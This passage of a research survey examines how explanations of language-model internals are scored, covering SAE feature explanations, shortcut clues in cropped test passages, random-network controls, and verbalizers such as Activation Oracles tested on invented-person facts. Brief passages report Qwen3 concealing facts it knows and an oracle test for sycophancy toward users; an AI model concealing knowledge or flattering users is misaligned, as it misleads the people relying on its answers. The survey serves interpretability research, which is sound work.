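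Chen gives a general limit on these rules. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of marks on activating and non-activating passages. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, such as "the centre is marked". For any rule $g$ that uses only the marks,

$$\text{BA}(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\bigr)$$

where BA is balanced accuracy. To see why, suppose the rule answers "yes" on a share $q_+$ of activating passages and $q_-$ of non-activating ones. Its balanced accuracy is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + q_+ - q_-)$, and the difference $q_+ - q_-$ cannot exceed TV.

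Suppose the centre is marked in 95% of activating passages and 5% of non-activating ones. If that is the only information available, TV is 0.90 and the limit is 0.95. The centre rule reaches this limit because it is right on 95% of each kind. A rule that also used the number of marks might do better.

If both kinds of passage have the same distribution of marks, TV is 0 and every such rule scores 0.5. Chen proposes fixing the problem by giving each non-activating passage the marks of a randomly chosen activating one. That should work in principle, but Chen has not built or tested such a set.

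The limit does not apply to a scorer that reads the text, but it sets the level such a scorer has to beat before its score alone is evidence that the explanation helped. The stored score of 0.838 does not beat that level, so a tester could not tell from the score whether the language models used the explanations as intended.

### Clues in simulation

Cropping affects simulation, where the scorer predicts an activation for every token. Suppose a test has twenty 17-token passages in which a feature fires equally strongly on the centre token and nowhere else, and five in which it never fires. Predicting 1 on every centre token and 0 elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.89. On Neuronpedia's real passages, where activity spreads to neighbouring tokens and varies in strength, the same prediction gives an average correlation of 0.732.

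OpenAI's simulation sets contain a different clue, because the published files list each neuron's five top-activating sequences before the random ones. Chen predicted activity on every token of those five and none elsewhere. On 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, this rule scored an average of 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. The result shows how much of a score can come from just telling active sequences from inactive ones. It is not evidence that GPT-4 cheated, because Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data and GPT-4 was never shown the order of the sequences.

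That credit can be separated from the credit for finding the right words. The overall correlation $r$ splits into two parts:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)} + r_b\sqrt{v\hat v}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within sequences, after subtracting each sequence's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the sequence averages. The quantity $v$ is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between sequences, and $\hat v$ is the same share for the predictions. A simulator that predicts one constant level for each sequence can score at most $\sqrt{v}$, which averages 0.288 on OpenAI's neurons. This maximum is nearly double GPT-4's score, and reaching it requires perfect predictions of which sequences are active but no information about which words matter.

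An explainer that cannot identify either drug could still offer the explanation "medical text". Given that explanation, a simulator could predict 5 on every word of the medical sequences and 0 on the rest, and earn most of the between-sequence credit.

### Did the scorers take the shortcut?

The available evidence suggests that the scorers mostly did not rely on the centre clue. A language model that followed it would have scored near 0.98 on the rebuilt items, well above the real scorers. Chen also checked the items where the clue gave the wrong answer, 16 for each of three scorers. Eleven were activating passages with an unmarked centre, and the scorers correctly accepted nine, nine and ten of them. All three also rejected the five non-activating passages with a marked centre. Sixteen items are too few to rule out some reliance on the clue, and Chen leaves open whether the scorers used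 the number of marks.

Scorers trained on such cropped passages are more likely to score well without a correct explanation. Chen trained a small model on stored passages from 360 features to predict which tokens fire, then tested it on 100 other features. It scored 0.526 with explanations, while the same model trained without them scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On uncropped text, the version with explanations scored only 0.193. The study did not include Choi and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator, but training a version without explanations is an easy control for any project that trains its own scorer.

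A shortcut could raise every score and still leave the features in the right order. Chen tested this by scoring 49 features on Neuronpedia's cropped passages and again on natural windows, which are 64-token stretches of web text cut so that the peak can fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The average score was 0.478 on the cropped passages and 0.331 on the natural windows, but the two sets also differ in length and composition. The two feature rankings had a correlation of 0.732. Chen concluded, under a decision rule fixed in advance, that harm to the ranking had not been demonstrated.

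That is weaker than a finding of no harm, because the decision rule could have missed moderate reordering. When Chen tried the rule on artificial rankings, it detected a problem in every trial only once cropping supplied about 70% of the weight.

### What shuffled explanations show

On natural windows, the position shortcut nearly disappears. The best single position, chosen after the fact and applied to all 49 features, scores 0.015. Jev scores 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Of the 0.331, 0.285 comes from within sequences, so Jev finds the right words as well as the right passages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

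This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about their own features and that both scorers can use it. It is harder to tell how much the explainer knew, because a shuffled explanation is usually about something unrelated and even a broad description can beat it. For example, "medical text" would easily beat "legal citations" as a description of the drug unit.

A stricter control would exchange explanations only among units on similar subjects. If the explainer had written "medical text" for the drug unit and for units about fractures and vaccines, the exchange would not change the score. The tester would learn that the explanations were too vague to tell the units apart, without knowing what any unit represented.

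### Explanations made too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines whether a scoring formula detects smaller errors. In one example, a neuron that fires on pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" has perfect recall, because it covers every picture on which the neuron fires. "Dog" has perfect precision, because the neuron fires on every dog. Only "pet" gets full marks on both, so a test that measures only recall or only precision will accept a wrong explanation.

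They turned this into two checks on 18 scoring formulas, using units from vision and language models. Both checks started from the labels for a correct concept. The first removed half of the positive labels at random, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The second added false positive labels until there were twice as many positives, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. A formula passed if, in each check, its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the units. It also had to meet this threshold on simulated neurons that matched their concepts perfectly.

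Balanced accuracy failed the second check. On real units, it reflected the extra labels in only 54% of cases. AUC, the ranking measure that van der Ben and colleagues used for detection, did so in 59%. Ordinary correlation did so in 99.9%, and F1, which combines precision and recall, did about as well.

Rarity explains most of the difference. Take a feature that fires on a fraction $p$ of passages, and an explanation that covers all of those plus an equal number of others. The wrongly accepted passages are a share $p/(1-p)$ of the inactive ones, so

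$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{p}{2(1-p)}$$

If the feature fires on one passage in 10,000, the score falls from 1 to 0.99995, which is too little to notice. The correlation between the labels and the feature's activity falls from 1 to about 0.71, and F1 falls to 0.67.

Switching to F1 will not help, however, if the tester keeps the usual balanced sample. With 100 activating passages and 100 random ones, two of which are medical, the explanation "medical text" has an F1 of 0.99. In the earlier example of a million ordinary passages, where 100 activate the drug unit and about 20,000 others are medical, its F1 would be 0.01. F1 counts only the mistakes in the sample, so the tester needs to either sample passages at their natural frequencies or include hard negatives.

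Correlation has the same weakness. It passed both checks when Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs evenly, but when half the sample came from the strongest activations, as in OpenAI's method, it detected the extra labels only 60% of the time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an early SAE paper from 2023, rescored its explanations on random fragments alone to check for this kind of bias. Random fragments are more representative, but a sparse feature may hardly fire on them.

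Tests that generate new text from an explanation have the opposite weakness. They would show that "medical text" is too broad, but they can miss an explanation that is too narrow. If the explainer noticed only some of the relevant cases and wrote "the interaction in elderly patients", every generated passage could activate the unit, and the explanation would score perfectly despite leaving out younger patients.

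Oikarinen and colleagues describe their checks as necessary but not sufficient. A formula that fails them cannot reliably show that the explainer was missing part of the concept. Even if a formula passes, it can still give a misleading score when the scorer has the same knowledge gap as the explainer, because the checks used correct labels and did not require a scorer to interpret an explanation.

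### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the whole procedure to versions of Pythia with random weights. Pythia is a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average size and spread. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised everything else. In a third, they used Pythia as it was before training. They trained new SAEs on each network and had Llama 3.1 70B explain and score 100 features per SAE.

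In the largest model, the fuzzing results for trained and random networks overlapped, but in the smallest models the random networks did relatively worse. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer networks, so comparing against random networks does not always give the same result.

A random network can still respond consistently to words, because the same token starts with the same vector each time and random weights preserve some of that consistency through the layers. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token in the trained model a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. Layout clues in fuzzing are therefore unlikely to account for the main result, since the same clues should have been available in this control.

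The random networks' features were mostly simple. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the random networks, where many features fired on one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had features that fired on a wide range of tokens and still had explanations that scored well.

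A feature that fires on the word "papers" is easy to explain correctly, and a high score for that explanation is justified. It would be a mistake to conclude from the score that the network had learned something about papers, or that the explainer had found out more than which word was marked.

Other explanations give features more abstract meanings. In one fully randomised network, the three strongest passages for a feature mention Starkville, a firm called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark, and the active token in each is "Stark". The explainer described the feature as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". The network had never been trained, so it had no concept of authority. That meaning must have come from the explainer, perhaps prompted by other passages it read.

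Heap and colleagues tested one family of models, and their point concerns average scores. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. Other measures can pass the same control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applied its own method, which searches for interpretable features in a model's raw dimensions instead of using an SAE, to random versions of three models. The average score was 0.608 for a random Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.801 for the trained one. Of the 175 features it looked for, none reached the threshold of 0.75 in the random Qwen or the random Gemma, but 11 did in the random Mistral.

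In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and restricted the SAE instead. They forced each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The average detection-style score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE.

That restriction leaves considerable room for learning. A direction of length 1 can meet it with a component of length 0.6 acquired in training, and the part of the SAE that determines when features fire was free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed that part at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. This SAE could still learn its features' directions and the thresholds at which they fire, but not which patterns they respond to. The stricter version is better evidence that learning matters, though 30%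 is still a lot of apparently interpretable features when those patterns are random.

A tester can also check whether a feature comes back when the SAE is retrained. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. Features that reappeared in nearly every SAE had higher detection scores than features that reappeared in almost none, so within a trained model the scores do reflect some property of the feature. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. Substring explanations require the least knowledge from an explainer, because it can write them from the spelling alone.

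## Whose knowledge the explanation reports

An explainer that works from marked text can misread the marks, but the marks come from the target model. A verbalizer's answer may instead come from the verbalizer's own training. Researchers test for this by giving another model the text without the activations, and by building target models that contain information the verbalizer lacks.

### Three ways to question an activation

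Patchscopes needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. Suppose the target has read "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin,". The tester saves the activation at the last token, gives the verbalizer the unfinished sentence "The official currency of x", and overwrites the activation at "x" with the saved one. The verbalizer then completes the sentence. When Li and colleagues tried this with an activation from one middle layer, the completion was about the United Arab Emirates and the dirham.

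The result depends on which layer the activation comes from and which layer it enters, and the tester doesn't know in advance which pair will work. Li and colleagues therefore insert each activation into every layer of the verbalizer in turn. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so this produces 32 answers, and they count the question as correct if any of the answers contains the right word.

LatentQA is the task of answering free-form questions about activations, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a verbalizer to do it. The training data consists of synthetic conversations in which the assistant has an instruction such as "act like a pirate". The verbalizer receives activations from a conversation and learns to answer questions about, for example, the assistant's tone. In Li and colleagues' tests, LIT receives the activations of every token at one layer and gives a single answer. It gets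 more activations than Patchscopes, but far fewer attempts.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train verbalizers on a wider range of tasks. They keep the LatentQA conversations and add yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. They also add a task in which the verbalizer predicts the words just before or after the tokens whose activations it receives. This last task makes up about 60% of roughly a million training examples. An Activation Oracle receives each activation $\mathbf{v}_i$ at a placeholder token, where it is added to the oracle's own activation $\mathbf{h}_i$:

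$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \|\mathbf{h}_i\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\|\mathbf{v}_i\|}$$

The formula rescales the target's activation to the same length as the oracle's own, so that neither dominates. Their relative strength affects how much the oracle hallucinates. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) doubled the strength of the inserted activation, and the oracle's score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 79% to 85%. They suggest that a stronger signal helps to overcome the oracle's prior predictions as a language model.

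### Answering without the activations

Li and colleagues began with six sets of factual questions that earlier papers had used to evaluate Patchscopes and LIT. They used Llama 3.1 8B as both the target and the verbalizer. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, with no activations. The table gives the share of correct answers. The column for rebuilt text belongs to a later experiment.

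| Question | Text only | Rebuilt text | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Food's country | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

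LIT did no better on average than a model that read only the text. With Mistral's Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27.

These averages weight each set equally. The two sets about athletes contain two thirds of the questions, and LIT beat the text-only model on both. If every question counted equally, LIT would lead the text-only model by 0.71 to 0.66. I would not make much of that lead, because an answer counts only if it appears within 20 tokens, and an ordinary chat model may use those on a preamble. The Patchscopes average is also unstable. It rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same jobs one after another instead of in parallel.

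The text-only baseline tests the questions, not the verbalizer. LIT never received the text, so it must have got the subject, New Zealand for example, from the activations. But either LIT or the model whose activations it read could have supplied the step from New Zealand to the dollar. If any competent reader of the text can answer a question, LIT's answer to it doesn't show which model supplied that step.

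### Rebuilding the text from the activations

A verbalizer can use the input text only if the activations preserve it. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues used a procedure called inversion, in which they trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to reconstruct the target's input from its activations at layer 15. The training set contained 8.8 million passages, none of them from the factual question sets.

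When inversion used the activations of every token, the rebuilt texts scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. An ordinary copy of Llama answered the questions almost exactly as well from the rebuilt texts as from the originals.

With a single activation, as in Patchscopes, the best inverter reached a BLEU score of 13. It reconstructed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Both are soccer grounds, so a question about the sport could still get the right answer. Answers based on these reconstructions scored about 0.3 on average. Patchscopes scored 0.38 with 32 attempts, but only about 0.1 with one choice of layers.

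A verbalizer could do well on these questions by recovering the text and answering as any reader would. The experiment shows that this method is enough to reach LIT's scores, but it doesn't prove that LIT works this way.

An answer may also come from the wording of the question. LIT correctly named the New Zealand dollar when asked what the official currency was. When the question added that the currency must be the shekel, LIT answered that it was "indeed the Shekel". It rejected the forint when the question suggested it more tentatively.

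### People who exist only in the target's training

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned the target, but not the verbalizer, on 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person. They then gave the target the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", passed its activations to the verbalizer, and asked the verbalizer for Aziz's favourite food and his other attributes.

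The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the plausible version, Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani. The shuffled version reassigns the attributes, so he comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue. The fantasy version uses made-up names and attributes, such as Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes for Llama 3.1 8B.

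| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT named the right country 72% of the time on the plausible version, twice as often as the text-only model. That result alone would look like a partial success, but many names suggest a country, so a verbalizer can guess the country as soon as it recovers the name.

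The shuffled version shows how much this matters. Li and colleagues took the target that had learned the shuffled facts and marked LIT's answers against the *plausible* ones. LIT named the plausible country 94% of the time, compared with 3% for the country the target had actually learned. In other words, it usually answered "Pakistan" about a target whose training said "France". This is the clearest result in the paper, because the two possible sources predict different answers and LIT gave the verbalizer's. (LIT's 94% is also higher than the 72% it scored when the target *had* learned the plausible facts, which suggests that these scores vary for reasons unrelated to what the target knows.)

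Patchscopes appears to do better on the shuffled version, but it benefits from having 32 attempts, since one correct answer is enough. When Li and colleagues prompted an ordinary Llama 32 times without any activations and scored it the same way, it averaged 0.08.

The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The target had learned the material, since it recalled between 50% and 92% of each attribute when prompted directly. A verbalizer that had never been trained on the word "Zephyrball" might be unable to produce it even if the activation represented the sport. Or the activation might not contain the sport at all. The target doesn't need to recall what Gravos plays to process "My name is Gravos Brixuna", and not everything a model's weights store about a person appears in the activations each time the name is mentioned.

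In the shuffled version, the activation may also have contained only Aziz's name. The verbalizer's output would still be wrong, because the correct response would have been that his country could not be determined.

### Teaching the verbalizer the invented world

Li and colleagues next tested whether the verbalizer would do better if it shared the target's knowledge. They built a larger fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. They trained the target on all 200 people and the verbalizer on 160, then tested on the other 40. The verbalizer's training data therefore covered the foods and sports of the invented world, but not the people in the test.

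They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that assigns an activation to one of the possible answers. A probe has no world knowledge, so it can learn only which activation patterns went with which answers among the 160 training people.

In a reverse test, the verbalizer, but not the target, had learned about the invented world. Because the target lacked these facts, Li and colleagues expected a faithful verbalizer to score zero.

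| Attribute | LIT, taught target | LIT, untaught target | Patchscopes, taught target | Patchscopes, untaught target | Linear probe, taught target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Music | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
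| Board game | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Teaching the verbalizer raised its scores above zero. Li and colleagues conclude that a verbalizer draws more on its own knowledge than on the activations, and that it may have to be trained on the same kind of data as its target.

Both results are weaker than they seem because there are few possible answers. With ten equally common answers, guessing would score 0.10, and if some answers were more common than others, always naming the most common one would score higher. The results include no guessing baseline, so it is unclear how much of LIT's 0.24 could come from guessing. The 0.10 baseline doesn't apply to Patchscopes, because 32 independent guesses among ten answers would include the right one 97% of the time.

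LIT averaged 0.24 when the target had been taught the facts and 0.27 when it hadn't, so there is no sign that the target's knowledge produced the 0.24.

But the activations may have contained very little for LIT to read. The probe had direct access to an activation and averaged only 0.25. A better probe might have found more, since this one used one token's activation from one layer and was trained on just 160 people. Without a better probe, LIT's low score could mean either that it failed to read the facts or that the activations barely contained them. The country results are even less informative, because the target itself recalled the right country only 20% of the time.

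The reverse test has a similar problem. Li and colleagues describe the verbalizer as reporting its own knowledge about people the target has never encountered. But before verbalizer training, this model could recall 66% to 97% of every attribute except country. If it had recovered the names and recalled its own facts about them, it should have scored well above 0.27, unless the later training had impaired its recall. The scores look to me more like the result of guessing from a short list of invented foods and sports. They do show that a verbalizer can get a substantial score from a target with no relevant knowledge, but they aren't good evidence that it was reporting its own facts about those people.

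A further experiment varied which models had learned the shuffled facts. When the verbalizer hadn't learned them, its accuracy was 0.01 to 0.03, whether or not the target had. When both models had learned them, accuracy was 0.19 to 0.35. The target's knowledge was therefore not enough for the verbalizer to answer accurately if it hadn't learned the facts itself. The printed results don't show whether the verbalizer's knowledge would be enough on its own, because they don't include a verbalizer that had learned the facts reading a target that hadn't.

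### Facts that only the target has learned

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the invented-people test with Activation Oracles and got a more favourable result. They built their own version of PersonaQA with 100 people and fine-tuned copies of four models on it. The attributes were real things, such as pizza and the board game mancala, so the oracles did not need new words. Each oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, which had not learned about these people.

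For the three open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer to about 14% with a fully trained oracle. Accuracy reached 35% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, but the choice of training data made no measurable difference for that model. On questions with two answer options, the oracles did clearly better than Patchscopes on all four models.

The oracle could not have obtained these answers through text inversion, because "My name is Maria Silva" does not mention pizza. It had also never read Maria's biography, so any accuracy beyond guessing must have come from facts the target had learned. This is the kind of privileged information Li and colleagues wanted to see.

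It's less clear how much of the 14% was better than guessing. The untrained verbalizer's 5% isn't quite a guessing rate, because training also teaches an oracle to give short answers in the expected form, and such answers may be more likely to name popular foods. The two-answer version reduces this problem because both answers are supplied. A direct control would be to give the oracle the activations for a different invented person and check that accuracy falls, much as testers shuffle explanations between features.

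Karvonen and colleagues do not know how high the score could have been. Often only three to five people shared an answer, too few to train a probe. The targets also answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance when asked about the same facts in yes-or-no form. An accuracy of 14% may therefore mean that the explainer missed facts that were present, or that it did reasonably well when most of the facts were absent.

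### The text-inversion objection

An Activation Oracle is trained mostly to predict nearby words. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) points out that this should make it very good at reconstructing text. If the text mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle's output is that the target is unsure about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have just repeated the topic.

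They tested this with word problems in two versions. A complete problem might give the length and width of a swimming pool, while the incomplete one gave only its floor area. From the target's responses, they selected 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in a response to either version. The target's state should have differed between versions even though the words were identical. The oracle gave both states the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing information, and when nothing was missing, it said something was 59% of the time.

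The result depends on the two states being different at those words. The target's state may have reflected the missing width at "floor area" but not at "That means we only need to". As with the invented people, a probe could show whether the information was present there.

In another test, Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle to explain why a reasoning model was about to abandon its line of thought, usually with the word "Wait". About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after they removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. In 15 further cases, they edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would stop for a different reason, but left the words at the tested position unchanged. Every time the oracle correctly updated its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before that position. For example, it correctly changed its explanation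 from algebraic identities to checking the last digit, but the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the tested position.

The oracle's own knowledge was a problem in tests on Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen3 conceals or declines to discuss facts it knows about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it knows the same facts. It sometimes revealed more of them when given no activations than when given real ones. Jakkli and colleagues think that training it as an oracle had partly undone its censorship. Someone who saw only the answers would have mistaken them for secrets read from Qwen3's activations.

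The later conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends two routine checks: using tasks that text inversion cannot solve and running the oracle without activations. The second check would have caught the problem with Qwen3.

Text inversion doesn't account for everything the oracles do. Jakkli and colleagues nudged the target towards talking like a pirate by adding a small vector to its activations. At a low strength, the oracle detected the change, but a language model that read only the text did not. They tested only one concept this way, so the result is limited, but it is a real exception to the objection.

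Bauer and colleagues, a group that includes Karvonen and Nanda, argue that some of the poor results come from how researchers score the oracles. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test of whether the target adjusts its answer to please the user (sycophancy), the original oracle scored 0.50 accuracy, which is chance. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and its AUC was 0.83. This doesn't fully answer Jakkli and colleagues, who had measured AUC on their own sycophancy test and found at most 0.60. Their test had only ten examples with a user's preference and ten without, so the true figure is uncertain.

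Bauer and colleagues also wrote new training questions to make text inversion less useful. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target's reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from that part's activations. This change alone raised the oracle's overall score from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance, and their full set of changes raised it to 0.44.

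These questions may exclude text inversion less well than they seem to. An oracle that is a copy of the target could reconstruct the first part of the reasoning and then continue it much as the target would. Claude might be unable to predict the continuation from the text, but the copy has a considerable advantage. A fair text-only baseline therefore has to give the full text to the same model as the target and let it continue.

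A simpler approach is to keep the text fixed and change the target's weights. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, using copies of a model that each concealed a different secret word. On identical text, an unchanged verbalizer named the word concealed by the copy it was reading at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Their verbalizers were natural language autoencoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train such verbalizers together with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the description.

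### Models that explain themselves

If verbalizers do best when they share the target's knowledge, the ideal verbalizer might be the target itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this idea on SAE features. (Their first author is not the Li of the PersonaQA experiments.)

Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to explain the features of Llama 3.1 8B. Each explainer received a feature's direction as if it were a word in its prompt, and learned to produce the feature's description from Neuronpedia. The researchers tested the explainers on 1,550 features not used in training, 50 from each layer. A language model judged how well each answer matched the Neuronpedia description, and a simulator measured how well the answer predicted the feature's activity. The researchers also asked the explainers to describe whole activations,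 which had not been part of the training. The table gives all scores out of 100.

| Explainer | Match with description | Simulation | Simulation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained mapping | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
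| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained mapping | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Description of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Untrained copy of the target | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Neuronpedia description | 100 | 43.3 | – |

The target model and its close relatives explained the target's internals best. Qwen3 was somewhat worse on new features and much worse on whole activations, where even an untrained copy of the target did better. The target also needed fewer examples to learn, reaching 71% of its final score for matching descriptions with 0.8% of the training features, while Qwen3 reached 35%. The same advantage appeared when the models predicted the effects of changes to a target's internals.

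This advantage seems to come mainly from sharing an internal format with the target rather than from being the same model. Llama 3 8B, a separate model from Llama 3.1 8B, did just as well. Llama 3.1 70B is larger and presumably knows more, but it needs a mapping to convert the target's activations into its own format. When the mapping began with random values, the 70B model did worse than Qwen3. When Li, Guo and colleagues first trained the mapping to line up the two models' activations on ordinary text, the 70B model equalled the target at simulating features. It remained well behind on whole activations, so either the mapping was imperfect or the target had some other advantage.

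The experiment also depends on the quality of the Neuronpedia descriptions, which an automated explainer wrote after reading example texts. If that explainer had labelled the drug-interaction feature "medical text", a model that gave the same answer would get full marks, while one that named the interaction might lose some. The simulator provides a partial check, since a label like "medical text" can also score well in simulation. The target's explanations slightly outscored the Neuronpedia descriptions in simulation, which Li, Guo and colleagues attribute to errors in the descriptions.

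The two groups' findings are compatible. Li, Guo and colleagues show that a model is good at turning its own feature directions into descriptions of text. They do not test whether the explainer can report a fact that the target has learned and the explainer hasn't. Few such facts exist when the explainer is a copy of the target.

### What matching the two models' knowledge buys

Activations are easier to read when the verbalizer and the target are the same model. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations on the six factual question sets, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 for Llama reading its own. In one case, Llama's text described paella as typical of the Balearic Islands, and Ministral gave the dish's country of origin as Japan. Shared knowledge also gives the verbalizer the words it needs, since a model that has never come across Zephyrball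 is unlikely to report it.

A copy can also complete a calculation that the target has only started. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave the target a description of an invented person ending in "Their name is" and inserted the resulting activation into the same layer of the verbalizer. When both models had learned the same facts, the verbalizer produced the full name 15% to 19% of the time. A verbalizer that had learned different facts never produced the full name, although it sometimes produced part of it from late-layer activations, probably because the target was already about to say it. Li and colleagues note that using the same model on both sides here is much like letting the target finish its own sentence. The tester could get the name more easily by asking the target.

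We can't tell from a correct answer alone whether the information came from the model being explained or from the verbalizer's own knowledge. Better training and a stronger verbalizer may make correct answers more common without making their source easier to identify.

A good compromise is to match the two models in almost everything, then change a few facts in the target. The oracle in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment could read the fine-tuned target because the two still had nearly the same internal format, but it had no other source for Maria's favourite food. Li and colleagues also suggest looking for natural differences, such as facts that became known after one model's training data ended. The tester can choose questions that the two models answer differently, then check whether giving the verbalizer the target's activations changes its answer to the target's. *When Activation Oracles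 Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training an oracle further on a fine-tuned model's activations can create blind spots for particular concepts instead of improving the oracle.

All of these tests require the researcher to know what the target has learned. They can show that a verbalizer can report a planted fact about pizza, which is good evidence that it reads at least some activations. The drug-interaction case is harder because the target may have learned a concept that neither the verbalizer nor the tester has. The closest experiment so far is the fantasy version of PersonaQA, where the verbalizers scored zero, and even there the researchers had an answer key.

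## Rebuilding the activation from its explanation

A tester who doesn't know what an activation represents can still test an explanation by trying to rebuild the activation from it. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, take this approach. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to recreate the activation from the description alone. If the second model succeeds, the description must contain a good deal of information about the activation. Chalnev (2026) independently arrived at much the same design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* and compared it to translating a text into another language and back.

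### The round trip

In the version by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the verbalizer is a full copy of the target that receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt. The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a simple learned formula converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

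Both models train on the same error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}(z)\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the original activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's description of it, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}(z)$ is the reconstruction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activations and descriptions. Every activation is first scaled to length 1, so only its direction matters.

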